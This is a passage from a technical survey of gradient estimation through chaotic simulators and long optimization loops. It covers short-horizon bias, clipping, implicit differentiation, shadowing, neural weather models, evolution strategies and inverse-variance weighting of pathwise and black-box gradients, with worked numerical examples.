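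*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) shows how this happens when an outer loop tunes the step size of an inner loop. The paper uses a bowl-shaped loss that is steep in some directions and shallow in others, with random noise in every gradient. Large steps make progress along the shallow directions, but the noise keeps the parameters bouncing across the steep ones. Smaller steps damp the bouncing, so the loss falls at once, but progress along the shallow directions nearly stops. An outer loop that evaluates the loss only a few updates ahead therefore reduces the step size too early.

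In a version with 1,000 variables, a schedule that minimized the loss after each next update ended with a loss of 63.86 after 250 updates. The best fixed settings reached 42.19, and a schedule optimized for the loss at update 250 reached 4.25. The gap between the two schedules required both noise and uneven curvature. Without noise, minimizing the loss after each next update worked as well as optimizing for the final loss.

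The same bias appeared in a small network trained on MNIST digits. Wu and colleagues chose the best step-size schedules for horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 updates, then trained the network with each schedule for 20,000 updates. The schedule chosen for 100 updates gave a final training loss more than 1,000 times that of the schedule chosen for 20,000, although the classification errors differed less. Their outer loop used unbiased gradients and optimized the short objectives thoroughly, so a better optimizer would not have helped. Some estimators developed for learned optimizers avoid truncation bias while still working on short pieces of the computation.

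### Clipping

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient whose length exceeds a limit. With a limit of 1, the gradient (300, 400), which has length 500, becomes (0.6, 0.8). This takes almost no computation and prevents one bad batch from ruining the parameters. Clipping is common in models of chaotic systems. *ChaosNexus* (2025), which forecasts many such systems, and *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (2026), which forecasts weather, both use a limit of 1.

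Clipping can't help if the direction of the gradient is wrong, and it adds bias. Suppose a derivative is 1 in nine runs out of ten and −19 in the tenth, so its average is −1. Clipping each value to between −1 and 1 changes the average to +0.8, and the optimizer moves the wrong way. Metz and colleagues tried clipping on the Ant with many combinations of step size and clipping limit, and no setting gave positive performance. Clipping is worth trying when explosions are rare and most gradients are sound.

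### Differentiating a fixed point

If an inner loop converges to a solution, the outer loop can differentiate the solution directly and ignore the path to it. At a fixed point s* = f(s*, θ), another step leaves the state where it is. Differentiating both sides with respect to θ gives ds*/dθ = A·ds*/dθ + B, where A and B are the Jacobians of the step with respect to the state and the parameters. Rearranging gives

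ds*/dθ = (I − A)⁻¹B,

where I is the identity matrix. This is implicit differentiation. Its main cost is solving a linear system with as many unknowns as the state has numbers. In return, the computer does not have to store the inner steps.

For the earlier example of gradient descent on ux²/2 − x at u = 1, A is 0.99 and B is −0.01 at the solution, so the formula gives the correct derivative of −1. If the solver stops early, the error in this derivative equals the remaining error in x. After 360 steps, this error is 0.27, while the unrolled derivative is still off by 1. The solver still has to get close to the solution, since both methods give the wrong sign at step 90.

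As Metz and colleagues point out, the method requires the loop to converge deterministically to a single fixed point. The logistic map s' = θs(1 − s) has a fixed point at s = 1 − 1/θ, which is 0.75 at θ = 4. The formula gives 1/16 for the derivative of this fixed point with respect to θ, but a chaotic trajectory does not settle there, so the derivative does not describe where the trajectory goes. In their box of disks, the method would suit initial states near a stable packing but not random ones.

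Physicists can sometimes avoid the simulation altogether. For example, a material's stiffness depends on how its energy curves around a minimum, so they can optimize that curvature directly. This works only if they know which feature of the energy controls the property they want.

### Shadowing a chaotic trajectory

Some objectives are long-run averages, such as the mean temperature in a climate model. These averages can respond smoothly to a parameter even when individual trajectories are chaotic. For the logistic map at θ = 4, the long-run average is 0.5 from almost every starting value, so its derivative with respect to the starting value is zero. As n grows, the average over the first n steps approaches 0.5, but its derivative grows roughly like 2ⁿ/n instead of approaching zero.

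Lea, Allen and Haine raised this problem for climate models in *Sensitivity analysis of the climate of a chaotic system* (2000) and proposed averaging the gradients of many short runs. Shadowing methods instead change which two runs the derivative compares. An ordinary derivative compares runs with slightly different parameters and the same starting state, and chaos drives them apart. Shadowing methods let the second run start from a different state, and search for one that keeps it close to the first run throughout.

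In a simple chaotic map, a run with a slightly changed parameter can stay close to the original run if its starting point also changes. Let s' = 2s + θ, keeping only the fractional part, and raise θ by a tiny amount δ. If both runs start at the same point, the gap between them grows to δ, 3δ, 7δ and so on. If the run with the larger θ starts δ lower, the gap stays at −δ, because each step doubles it to −2δ and the increase in θ adds δ back.

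*Least Squares Shadowing sensitivity analysis of chaotic limit cycle oscillations* (Wang, Hu and Blonigan, 2012) turns the search for a nearby run into a least-squares problem. The resulting derivative converges to the derivative of the infinitely long average, and the paper demonstrates the method on several periodic and chaotic systems. The method requires solving a system of equations that links all the time steps. Later versions reduce the computation by treating only the unstable directions.

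Shadowing suits systems whose long-run averages do not depend on where they start, so it does not suit the Ant's first 400 steps from a standing start or a training run whose result depends on its initial weights. Long-run averages are the natural objective for climate and turbulence, but even there the two 2026 papers described above differentiate through a shorter stretch of the simulation instead.

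### Substituting a learned model

Another option is to train a network to imitate the simulator and differentiate through the network. One pass can replace many small simulation steps, so the network is often faster and easier to differentiate than the simulator. This doesn't remove chaos, and gradients still exploded in the neural Lorenz model.

In reinforcement learning, many methods therefore differentiate through only a few steps of the learned model and add a value function, a second network that predicts the total future reward from the state reached. In the example of the action that costs 1, the first five payments add up to 0.82, and the state is then 0.59. Each unit of state is worth 2 in future payments, so an accurate value function adds 1.18 and restores the full 2. The truncation bias shrinks as the value function becomes more accurate.

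Training the learned simulator raises the problem of long unrolls again. The simplest method trains the network to predict the next state from a true one, but in use the network receives its own predictions instead. *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud* (2026) identifies the resulting feedback loop as the main cause of instability in long weather forecasts. In this loop, errors make the inputs unfamiliar, and unfamiliar inputs lead to larger errors. Training on rollouts, in which the network runs for several steps on its own output, exposes it to these inputs. Adding a little noise to the training inputs serves a similar purpose and takes less compute.

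Rollouts can also provide gradients that link later errors to earlier steps. List and colleagues separated the two benefits by training some networks with the full gradient and others with the gradient blocked between steps. One test system was the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, a standard chaotic benchmark, with a Lyapunov exponent of 0.08 per step. A small difference therefore grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, in 12 steps. With blocked gradients, longer rollouts improved accuracy up to about 6 steps, but accuracy deteriorated quickly beyond that. Training with full gradients remained stable up to about 18 steps.

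When the network corrected a conventional solver, training on rollouts with blocked gradients reduced the error by 33% on average compared with one-step training, and full gradients reduced it further. Splitting the backward pass of a six-step rollout into two or three pieces brought no real improvement. Gradients don't explode much over so few steps, so truncation removes useful information for little benefit.

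The blocked version is useful because most existing scientific solvers are not differentiable. List and colleagues found that networks correcting such a solver were on average 13.3 times as accurate as networks of the same size that predicted the whole step without a solver. A research group can get much of the benefit without rewriting its simulator.

### How far weather models differentiate

*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) comb ​ines a differentiable solver for large-scale air movement with a network that represents smaller processes such as cloud formation. The model, NeuralGCM, was trained by backpropagating through whole forecasts. These were 6 or 12 hours long at first, because an untrained model cannot forecast several days ahead, and grew to about three days for the deterministic versions and five for the one with random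 inputs. In the coarsest version, a three-day forecast takes 360 solver steps of 12 minutes each. That version runs the network only once per simulated hour to limit backpropagation through it.

At longer lead times, the loss also filters out small features whose positions chaos has made unpredictable, so the model isn't penalized for putting them in slightly the wrong place.

Purely neural weather models take fewer, larger steps. *Learning to Advect* (2026) lengthens its rollouts from 2 to 12 steps of six hours and backpropagates through all of them. Its longest rollouts cover three days, the same as those of NeuralGCM's coarsest version, with a thirtieth as many steps. Chaos amplifies errors over simulated time, so the number of steps alone is a poor guide to how much they grow.

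Memory is often the tighter limit. *FuXiWeather2* (2026), which alternates between forecasting and taking in new observations, trains over four cycles, starting from existing forecasts because a blank start would need many more cycles. *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* differentiates only the last step of its longer rollouts, which keeps memory use constant. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) describes how Aurora, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, saves memory by training only small added matrices during this stage.

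Short training rollouts can produce models that stay stable over decades of simulated time. Kochkov and colleagues started 37 two-year simulations from different dates, and 35 finished without becoming unstable. Of 37 forty-year simulations with a coarser version, 22 finished, and these reproduced the observed warming trend when given historical sea temperatures. The team had tried many training settings to find stable models, so these success rates do not apply to every model trained this way.

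Later tests show how much stability depends on other design choices. In *Benchmarking atmospheric circulation variability in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025), all 37 runs of a NeuralGCM version with fixed average surface pressure lasted from 1980 to 2023. Newer versions that handle rainfall were less stable. *A PMP-inspired Evaluation Framework for Assessing Deep-Learning Earth System Models* (2026) found that only three runs of one version and none of another remained stable through 2014.

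Long training rollouts are also not necessary for stability. ACE2, a neural model trained on six-hour steps, stayed stable in both comparisons. *Improved Precipitation Variability in the Community Atmosphere Model* (2026) reports that a climate model ran stably for 15 simulated years with a new storm component trained on the output of a finer simulation. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026) ran nine neural weather models for 2,920 six-hour steps. Aurora and two others tracked the seasons closely throughout, but the minimum temperatures in three of the other models soon drifted away from the record.

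A stable model can still respond wrongly to a change in climate. NeuralGCM's response was plausible when Kochkov and colleagues raised sea temperatures by 1 or 2 degrees, but not when they raised them by 4. They expect some processes, such as the feedback between clouds and warming, to need a different training method, because their effect on a forecast of a few days is too small for the model to learn from.

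## Estimating a gradient from function values with evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) need only the objective's value, so they can be used when there is no usable gradient. They perturb the parameters at random, score each perturbed copy, and move the parameters towards the perturbations that scored better.

### From scores to a slope

Let F be the objective, θ the parameters and ε a vector of independent standard normal random numbers, one per parameter. Each perturbed copy has parameters θ + σε, where σ (sigma) is the perturbation scale. The smoothed objective is J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)], where E means the average over all ε.

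Differentiating inside this average would bring back the slope of F. A change of variable avoids that. With y = θ + σε, J becomes a weighted average of F over every possible y, and the weight p is the normal density centred on θ:

J(θ) = ∫ F(y) p(y − θ) dy, with p(u) proportional to exp(−|u|²/2σ²).

Now θ appears only in the weights. Moving θ leaves F(y) unchanged at every point and only alters how much each point counts. The derivative of p(y − θ) with respect to θ is p(y − θ) times (y − θ)/σ², so

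∇J(θ) = E[F(y)(y − θ)/σ²] = (1/σ) E[F(θ + σε) ε].

*Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (Nesterov, 2011) gives this derivation. The ES algorithm replaces the average over all ε with an average over a population of N random draws, then takes an ordinary gradient step. F may have jumps or no derivative anywhere, as long as its average exists.

For example, the loss F(θ) = θ² has a slope of 6 at θ = 3. With σ = 0.1 and ε = 1, the perturbed loss is 3.1² = 9.61 and the estimate is 96.1. With ε = −1, the loss is 2.9² = 8.41 and the estimate is −84.1. Both estimates are far from the true slope, but their average is exactly 6.

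### Evaluating plus and minus

For any ε, the estimate in this example is 90ε + 6ε² + 0.1ε³. The useful term, 6ε², averages 6. The 90ε term averages zero, but it gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 91. Its coefficient is the loss at the centre, 9, divided by σ, so adding 1,000 to the loss would raise the standard deviation to about 10,000 without moving the minimum. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) isolates the same term by showing that plain ES equals an estimate based on differences from the central score, plus noise proportional to that score.

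Subtracting F(θ) from every score removes the term. So does evaluating each perturbation with both signs:

ε · [F(θ + σε) − F(θ − σε)] / 2σ.

The estimate's average is the same as before because −ε is as likely as ε. In the example, the estimate becomes 6ε², with a standard deviation of 8.5. Averaging two unpaired draws takes the same number of evaluations but gives a standard deviation of 64.

The two members of a pair should share random seeds, so that noise from the choice of data batch or the simulator's random events also cancels in the difference. In a chaotic simulation this noise may cancel only partly, because the two runs diverge even with the same seed.

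If every loss lies between 0 and M, the variance of an ES estimate has an upper limit that does not depend on how steep F is. The variance of a pathwise estimate has no such limit. The unpaired ES estimate for one parameter is never larger than M|ε|/σ, so its variance is at most M²/σ². A paired estimate uses the difference between two losses, and its limit is a quarter as high. On a smooth slope that difference is small, so the paired variance falls well below the limit.

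### A bowl with ripples

The rippled toy loss of Metz and colleagues, 0.1·sin(wx/π) + (x/10)² + 0.1, allows an exact comparison, again with σ = 0.3. The slope to be estimated is practically that of the bowl, (x/10)², so it is about 0 at x = 0 and about 0.2 at x = 10.

In a pathwise sample, the ripple adds a slope that varies between ±0.1w/π, which is ±3.2 at w = 100 and ±32 at w = 1,000. The perturbations spread over several ripples, so the variance is close to half the square of the maximum slope, which is 5.1 at w = 100 and a hundred times larger, 507, at w = 1,000.

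An unpaired black-box sample at x = 0 is ε times the loss, divided by 0.3. The constant 0.1 contributes 0.01 to the average of the squared numerator, the ripple contributes 0.005 and the bowl about 0.0005. Dividing the total by 0.3² gives a variance of 0.17, which does not depend on the frequency w.

At x = 10 the loss is about 1.1, and the variance of the unpaired sample rises to 13.7. This is higher than the variance of the pathwise estimate at w = 100, even though the ripples are the same height as before. Pairing reduces the variance to at most 0.14. At w = 1,000, estimating the slope of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.02 would take about 1.3 million samples with the pathwise method, while 340 pairs are enough.

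Without the ripples, the pathwise estimate has the lower variance instead. At x = 10 its variance is 0.000036, while the paired estimate's is 0.08, about 2,200 times as large. A user who doesn't know which case applies can measure both variances or mix the two estimates.

### Choosing sigma

If σ is too small, noise dominates the estimate. Suppose each evaluation has its own random error with variance s². The error adds s²/(2σ²) to the variance of the paired estimate for every parameter, so halving σ quadruples the added variance. A small σ also smooths the objective too little. In the rippled bowl with w = 100, the smoothed ripple still has slopes of up to 0.9 at σ = 0.05, far more than the bowl's slope of 0.2. At σ = 0.1, the ripple's slopes reach only 0.02.

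If σ is too large, the optimum of the smoothed objective can move away from that of the original. Consider a loss that has its minimum at 0 and rises away from it with slope 1 on the left and slope 10 on the right. Because the right side is ten times as steep, the smoothed minimum lies 1.34σ to the left of 0, where only one perturbation in eleven crosses 0. Smoothing a quadratic bowl only adds a constant, so its minimum does not move at any σ.

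*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) showed these effects on two-dimensional landscapes. One was a hill of reward with a small hole of zero reward at its peak. With σ = 0.16, ES settled in the middle of the hole because most perturbed copies landed on the high-reward ground around it. With σ = 0.04, most copies stayed out of the hole, and with σ = 0.002, ES stayed at the edge of the hole, as ordinary gradient ascent did. On a ridge that narrows as it rises, ES with σ = 0.12 stopped partway, while a method that followed the gradient climbed to the end.

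A large σ helped elsewhere. On a slope interrupted by small local peaks, ES passed all the peaks with σ = 0.16, but got stuck on the last one with σ = 0.048 and on the first with σ = 0.002. ES also crossed a flat gap with zero reward when σ was 0.18, because some copies landed on the far side. Gradient ascent with enough momentum crossed the gap too, but it also ran off a cliff that had no reward beyond it. ES stopped at the cliff because none of its copies received any reward beyond it.

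ES therefore favours parameters whose neighbours also score well. Lehman and colleagues tested this on a simulated humanoid robot controlled by a network with about 167,000 weights. They compared controllers of similar performance from ES, a genetic algorithm and TRPO, a gradient-based reinforcement-learning method. When they perturbed the weights, the ES controllers lost much less performance than the others. Favouring such parameters is useful if the weights will later be rounded or altered, but it rules out solutions that need precise values.

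The right σ also depends on the number of parameters n, because each perturbation has a length of about σ√n. In the humanoid experiment σ was 0.02, so each copy lay about 8 units from the centre. Nesterov bounds the gap between the smoothed and the original objective by σ²Ln/2, where L is the maximum rate of change of the gradient. To keep this bound fixed as n grows, σ has to shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

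In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) showed that if σ shrinks faster than that, the ES update converges to the ordinary gradient as n grows, for a broad class of objectives that includes some with jumps. Such a small σ keeps updates stable in a large model, but it removes the smoothing that would carry the optimizer across gaps and ripples in the objective. The smoothing isn't needed when the ordinary gradient is informative and the only problem is that it can't be computed.

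### The price of dimension

The rippled bowl has only one parameter. With n parameters, a single pair of evaluations measures the slope along one random direction ε, which is usually nearly perpendicular to the gradient when n is large. On a linear objective with gradient g, the paired estimate is (g·ε)ε. Its average is g, but its average squared length is n + 2 times that of g, so almost all of the estimate is noise at right angles to the gradient. An optimizer can average about n pairs for each update or take steps about n times smaller. Both options take about n times as many evaluations.

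Nesterov's theorems confirm the factor of n for smooth convex objectives. For convex objectives with kinks, the factor is still n if the method has exact directional derivatives. If it has only differences of function values, the factor in his analysis is n².

In *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) studied noisy objectives in n dimensions, where both evaluations in a pair share the same noise. After the same number of steps, methods using these pairs have an error about √n times that of stochastic gradient descent. Since the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, they need about n times as many steps to reach the same error. Duchi and colleagues also proved that no method using such pairs can improve on this rate by more than constant or logarithmic factors.

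Separate noise in every evaluation is much more damaging. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, proved that the error after T evaluations shrinks no faster than √(n/T), even for objectives that curve upward in every direction, whereas with noisy gradients it shrinks like 1/T. To cut the error to a tenth, an optimizer needs 100 times as many noisy values, or ten times as many noisy gradients. Shamir (2012), in *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that the number of evaluations needed in this setting grows at least as fast as n². Sharing seeds within each pair is therefore worth some effort when a simulator allows it.

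In general, a better method cannot remove the factor of n. Gasnikov and colleagues describe a 2026 proof of this for smooth convex objectives. It covers every method based on exact function values, whether randomized or deterministic, except at very high accuracy. *Near-Optimal Deterministic Exact-Value Complexity for Smooth Convex Optimization* (2026) gives a closely related result for deterministic methods.

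*Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, 2026) proves that, for convex objectives with kinks, deterministic methods need about n² exact function values, up to logarithms, to reach an accuracy of order 1/√n, while methods that use gradients need about n. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro found the proof, and the proof checker Lean verified it. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (2026) gives a lower bound for randomized methods on such objectives that is also close to the best possible.

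Some of this work can be done in parallel. For convex objectives with kinks, Gasnikov and colleagues describe a method whose total number of evaluations grows with n, while the number of sequential rounds grows only with n to the power 1/4. For a million parameters, the number of sequential rounds grows by a factor of about 32. The work added by a large n may also be small compared with the work added by chaos. A million parameters multiply the work of ES by about as much as ten extra steps of the logistic map multiply the work of the pathwise estimate.

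### When only a few directions matter

The factor of n describes the worst case, in which the objective curves in every direction. Suppose instead that the loss near θ is a quadratic bowl with a different curvature along each of n perpendicular directions. The noise in an ES step pushes the parameters along all of them, and the harm it does is proportional to the sum of the curvatures. An exact gradient step has to respect only the largest one. For a gradient along the most curved direction, the best ES step from a single pair lowers the loss less than the best gradient step by a factor of

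(sum of the curvatures) / (largest curvature) + 2.

If all n curvatures are equal, this is n + 2, as before. If ten are equal and the rest are zero, it is 12, whether the model has a thousand parameters or a billion, because noise in the flat directions moves the parameters without changing the loss. The sum of the curvatures divided by the largest one is one definition of effective dimension.

*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of how effective dimension can stay fixed while n grows. Duplicating every input of a linear model doubles the number of weights but doesn't change which predictions the model can represent. ES behaves as it did before if the noise and step size are rescaled. In the paper's Atari experiments, a larger network did slightly better on average than a smaller one.

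Gasnikov and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning a language model also has a low effective dimension. This is hard to check in advance because a user who can't compute gradients usually can't compute curvatures either. A practical test is to double the population and measure the progress per update. If it nearly doubles, noise in the gradient estimate was limiting progress.

Knowledge about the solution can also reduce the number of function values needed. Gasnikov and colleagues report that the factor falls from n to about √n when the sum of the parameters' absolute values has a known limit and the method exploits it. Choosing directions at random can help too. *Lower Bounds for Smooth Nonconvex Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) describes a family of functions on which a randomized method needs far fewer values than any deterministic one.

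### Robots and Atari games in 2017

Salimans and colleagues revived interest in ES by training neural networks to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Their version kept σ fixed, evaluated perturbations in pairs and replaced each score with its rank in the population. Ranking stops one extreme score from dominating the update. It discards the sizes of the differences between scores, but Jamieson and colleagues had found that a method using only noisy comparisons can reduce its error with the number of queries T at the best rate possible for methods that use noisy function values.

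The method required each worker to broadcast only one number per episode, because every worker had the others' random seeds and could reconstruct their perturbations. On one machine with 18 processor cores, a simulated humanoid took about 11 hours to learn to walk. On 80 machines with 1,440 cores, it took 10 minutes.

To reach TRPO's final score on six robot tasks, ES needed between 0.3 times as many simulation steps as TRPO (on a swimmer) and 7.9 times as many (on a two-legged walker). ES scored higher than the published results of A3C, a standard reinforcement-learning method, on 23 of 51 Atari games and lower on the other 28. ES used about three times as much game data as A3C but roughly the same amount of network computation, because it needed no backward passes and no value function.

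The paper argues on theoretical grounds that ES has an advantage when episodes are long. Policy-gradient methods, the main alternative, add noise to the actions instead of the parameters. For an episode of T actions, their basic gradient estimate is the total reward multiplied by a sum of T terms, one for each random action. If these terms are uncorrelated, the variance of the sum grows in proportion to T. ES draws one perturbation for the whole episode, so the variance of the corresponding term in its estimate doesn't depend on the episode's length.

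Two things limit this advantage. The total reward can vary more in longer episodes, which affects both estimates. Most policy-gradient methods also reduce the effective T by discounting later rewards or learning a value function. This biases the gradient if actions have long-lasting effects, so ES should have the largest advantage in those cases when no good value function is available.

Salimans and colleagues tested the prediction on the game Pong by letting the network choose an action every one, two, three or four frames. The number of decisions per game varied up to fourfold, but learning took about 100 updates in each case. Running a complete episode to get each score is still slow when episodes are very long. A later variant, persistent ES, updates the parameters after each short piece of an episode.

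### Following a slope, or selecting survivors

Despite its name, this kind of ES has little in common with natural selection. A genetic algorithm keeps the best members of its population, mutates them and repeats. The simplest version, which Nesterov traces to early random optimization, tries one random perturbation and keeps it if the objective improves. In both cases, the method selects parameters it has already evaluated. ES discards all its perturbed copies and moves to a weighted combination of them, which it may never have evaluated. Poor copies contribute as much as good ones, because a bad score in one direction is evidence for moving in the opposite direction.

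On a smooth slope in many dimensions, combining the copies makes better use of the evaluations than selecting the best one. Suppose a linear objective has 10,000 parameters and the budget is 100 evaluations. The best of 100 random perturbations typically has a cosine of about 0.025 with the gradient, while an ES estimate from 50 pairs has a cosine of about 0.07. Selection works better when good solutions are isolated, because it can keep a rare success that averaging would dilute. It also works on objects that cannot be averaged, such as programs.

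CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) learns the shape of the distribution it samples from as well as its centre. For the loss 10,000x² + y², a perturbation small enough for x barely changes the loss through y, so equal noise in both gives almost no signal about y. CMA-ES learns from its successful samples to perturb y about 100 times as far as x. It can also learn a tilted distribution when several parameters have to change together.

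CMA-ES maintains a full covariance matrix, which has about n²/2 distinct entries for n parameters, or 5,050 for 100 parameters and 500 billion for a million. Salimans and colleagues describe CMA-ES as extremely successful in low and medium dimensions, and it is a sensible first choice for tuning a few dozen continuous settings of a simulator. For larger models, researchers have to reduce the number of adjustable parameters first. Sarkar and colleagues cite a 2025 method that does this for language models by adding matrices and letting CMA-ES tune only a small set of scaling factors within them.

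### When no nearby score gives a hint

ES can find a direction only if some perturbations score differently from others. If all the scores are equal, every paired estimate is exactly zero. In the earlier step-function example, 16% of perturbations from θ = −1 reach the reward when σ = 1, but only about one in 3.5 million do when σ = 0.2. The smoothed objective still has a slope there, but ES could not detect it with any realistic population size.

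Raising σ works for one parameter but soon fails as the number of parameters grows. Suppose the reward appears only when 20 parameters each exceed a threshold that lies one σ away. The chance that a random perturbation meets all 20 conditions is about 10⁻¹⁶. If 19 of the conditions earned partial rewards, ES could satisfy them one by one. The best remedy is therefore often to redesign the objective to reward partial success.

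Changing how the parameters affect behaviour can also help. In some Atari games, Salimans and colleagues found that randomly perturbed networks tended to repeat a single action whatever was on the screen, so their scores carried no information. Normalizing the networks' internal signals made them more sensitive to the image, and the perturbed networks then tried more varied actions and sometimes earned rewards. ES still scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must complete a long sequence of moves before earning any points.

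## Combining gradient estimates when a simulator has contacts and jumps

A simulated robot moves smoothly most of the time, but occasionally a foot lands or an object slips. The pathwise gradient usually works well during the smooth stretches but can be badly wrong at the contacts. Some methods therefore combine it with a black-box estimate, while others change how the simulator handles contact so that the pathwise gradient stays usable.

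### Rare samples that carry the whole gradient

In the step-function example of Suh and colleagues, every pathwise sample is zero, so the error can't be detected from the samples. Many simulators replace such jumps with steep ramps. This makes the pathwise estimate unbiased in theory, but with a limited number of samples it can look the same as it does for the step function, which Suh and colleagues call empirical bias. Their simplest example is a random variable that equals 1/β with probability β and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 1 and its variance is 1/β − 1. At β = 0.001 the variance is 999, yet about 90% of batches of 100 samples contain only zeros and so have a sample mean and variance of 0.

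Friction has this effect in simulators. The friction force opposes sliding, so it flips abruptly when the direction of sliding reverses. Simulators often replace the flip with a ramp, and a narrower ramp is more realistic. Suppose the ramp rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.01, and the perturbations are centred on it with sigma = 1. About one sample in 250 lands on the ramp, where the slope is 100, and the rest give a slope of zero. The true smoothed slope is 0.4 and the variance of a single sample's slope is about 40, but about two thirds of 100-sample batches miss the ramp entirely, so their measured variance is zero. Halving the width doubles the true variance and makes a measured variance of zero more likely.

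### Weighting each estimate by its variance

A weighted average of two independent, unbiased estimates of the same gradient has the lowest variance when each weight is inversely proportional to that estimate's variance. If the black-box estimate has a variance of 4 and the pathwise estimate has a variance of 100, the pathwise weight is 4/(4 + 100), or about 0.04, and the combined variance is 1/(1/4 + 1/100), or about 3.85. An equal-weight average would have a variance of 26. If the pathwise variance falls to 1 in a smoother region, its weight rises to 0.8 and the combined variance drops to 0.8.

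*PIPPS* (Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2018) applied this rule to controllers trained inside a learned model of a physical system. In one task, swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart, shifting the controller's parameters along a line raised the variance of the pathwise gradient about 400,000-fold. Using a single weight for the whole run would then give the pathwise gradient almost no influence.

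Their total propagation algorithm chooses a new weight at every step of the backward pass. It computes both estimates, measures their variances across the simulated runs, and passes the weighted average back to the previous step. Pathwise derivatives through a few steps can therefore contribute even when the derivative through the whole run is useless. In a setting where the full pathwise variance was over a million times that of the alternatives, total propagation reduced the variance by 10–50% with 250 or fewer simulated runs.

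Parmas and colleagues repeated each learning experiment 100 times. Their black-box estimate used random noise in the model's predicted states and the resulting costs, without differentiating those costs. On a unicycle-balancing task, the pathwise gradient succeeded in 80% of experiments, the black-box estimate in 47% and the combination in 94%. On the cart task with standard noise, the rates were 74%, 96% and 99%. With 16 times the noise variance, they were 11%, 45% and 40%. The combination was not always best, but it stayed close to the better of the two individual estimates.

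The rule needs the true variances, but in practice they have to be estimated from samples. In the friction example, one black-box sample has a variance of about 0.34, so the pathwise weight should be below 0.01. When all 100 pathwise samples miss the ramp, the pathwise estimate is wrongly 0, but its measured variance is also zero, so it gets a weight of 1 and the combined slope is 0. When a single sample hits the ramp, the measured variance jumps to 100 and the weight falls almost to zero. On average, the combined slope is about a third of the true one.

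### Two checks for jumps

Suh and colleagues limit the weight on the pathwise estimate according to its distance B from the black-box estimate. Let ε be the margin of error of the black-box estimate and γ the largest error the user will accept. The weight is the smaller of the inverse-variance weight and (γ − ε)/B. The combined estimate then lies at most γ − ε from the black-box estimate, which lies within ε of the true gradient, so the combined estimate's error is at most γ.

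For example, suppose the pathwise slope is 0, the black-box slope is 0.4, ε is 0.05 and γ is 0.1. The cap is 0.05/0.4 = 0.125, and the combined slope is 0.35. If ε exceeds γ, the method uses the black-box estimate alone.

Suh and colleagues tested this on small physical problems. In one, a force pushes a block into a second block, which should end up at a target. The pathwise gradient did better with a soft contact spring (stiffness 10), the black-box estimate did better with a stiff one (1,000), and the combination matched the better one each time. In a friction task, the pathwise gradient improved fastest at first but then drove the object off the edge of a box, because its samples carried no information about the drop. In a tennis-like game, a 21-parameter controller trained with the pathwise gradient still missed many balls, while controllers trained with the other two methods learned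 to return them. The combination was slightly faster than the black-box estimate in both the friction task and the game.

*Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) reran these experiments and found the cap hard to use. The tolerance γ has the same units as the gradient, so it depends on the task, and the values used ranged from 0.005 to 100 million. With few samples, ε is large and the method uses the black-box estimate even where the objective is smooth and the pathwise gradient would help most.

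Their replacement is a test that asks whether the sampled slopes can account for the variation in the objective. Let V be the measured variance of the pathwise samples, g their average, and Var(F) the variance of the objective's values over the same perturbations. The test passes if

V + margin ≥ 2(1 − c)·Var(F)/σ² − 2|g|²,

where the margin allows for sampling error and c for departures from a quadratic shape. A smooth objective can vary because it has an overall slope, which shows up in g, or because its slope changes, which shows up in V. If the objective varies more than both can explain, it has probably jumped somewhere between the samples.

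At the edge of the step function with sigma = 1, half the samples return 1 and half return 0, so Var(F) is 0.25. With c = 0.3, the right side of the test is 0.35. The left side is zero apart from the margin, so the test fails and the method uses only the black-box estimate. For a straight line of slope a, the right side is −0.6a² and the test passes, so the method applies ordinary inverse-variance weights.

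Onoda and colleagues kept c at 0.3 throughout, and any value between 0.1 and 0.9 worked about as well on their optimization tasks. The test also needs fewer samples than the cap. On a linear objective with 128 parameters, estimating the statistic behind the cap took about 65 times as many samples as estimating the variance of the objective's values to the same relative precision. Training may not speed up by as much, because this comparison covers only the precision of the statistics. On the friction and tennis tasks, training stalled with plain inverse-variance weighting but kept improving with either the cap or the new test.

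### Robot benchmarks where variance was the main problem

Onoda and colleagues then ran tests on three standard simulated robots: a cart with a pole, a one-legged hopper and the four-legged Ant. To make jumps a bigger problem, they raised the contact stiffness to 10 times its usual value for the Ant and 50 times for the hopper. They gave each time step and each motor command its own inverse-variance weight instead of using their jump test. This required no extra simulation, because they measured the variance across simulations that were already running in parallel.

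Per-step weights gave the highest rewards on the Ant and the hopper. A single inverse-variance weight came second on the hopper. On the Ant, the single weight did about as well as GIPPO, an earlier method that adds simulator gradients to PPO, and both clearly beat either estimate alone. GIPPO failed to learn on the stiff hopper, where even the black-box estimate beat the pathwise gradient. On the cart, which has no contacts, every method except the black-box estimate alone reached a similar reward. At the usual contact stiffness, per-step weights matched or slightly beat the single weight.

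Onoda and colleagues tested Suh and colleagues' cap on the Ant and the hopper with values of γ from 10 to a million, and none consistently beat plain inverse-variance weighting. If undetected jumps had been limiting the robots' performance, some value should have helped. Onoda and colleagues conclude that variance matters more than empirical bias on these benchmarks. The stiff pushing task, where they expected a biased gradient but found a noisy one, had suggested the same.

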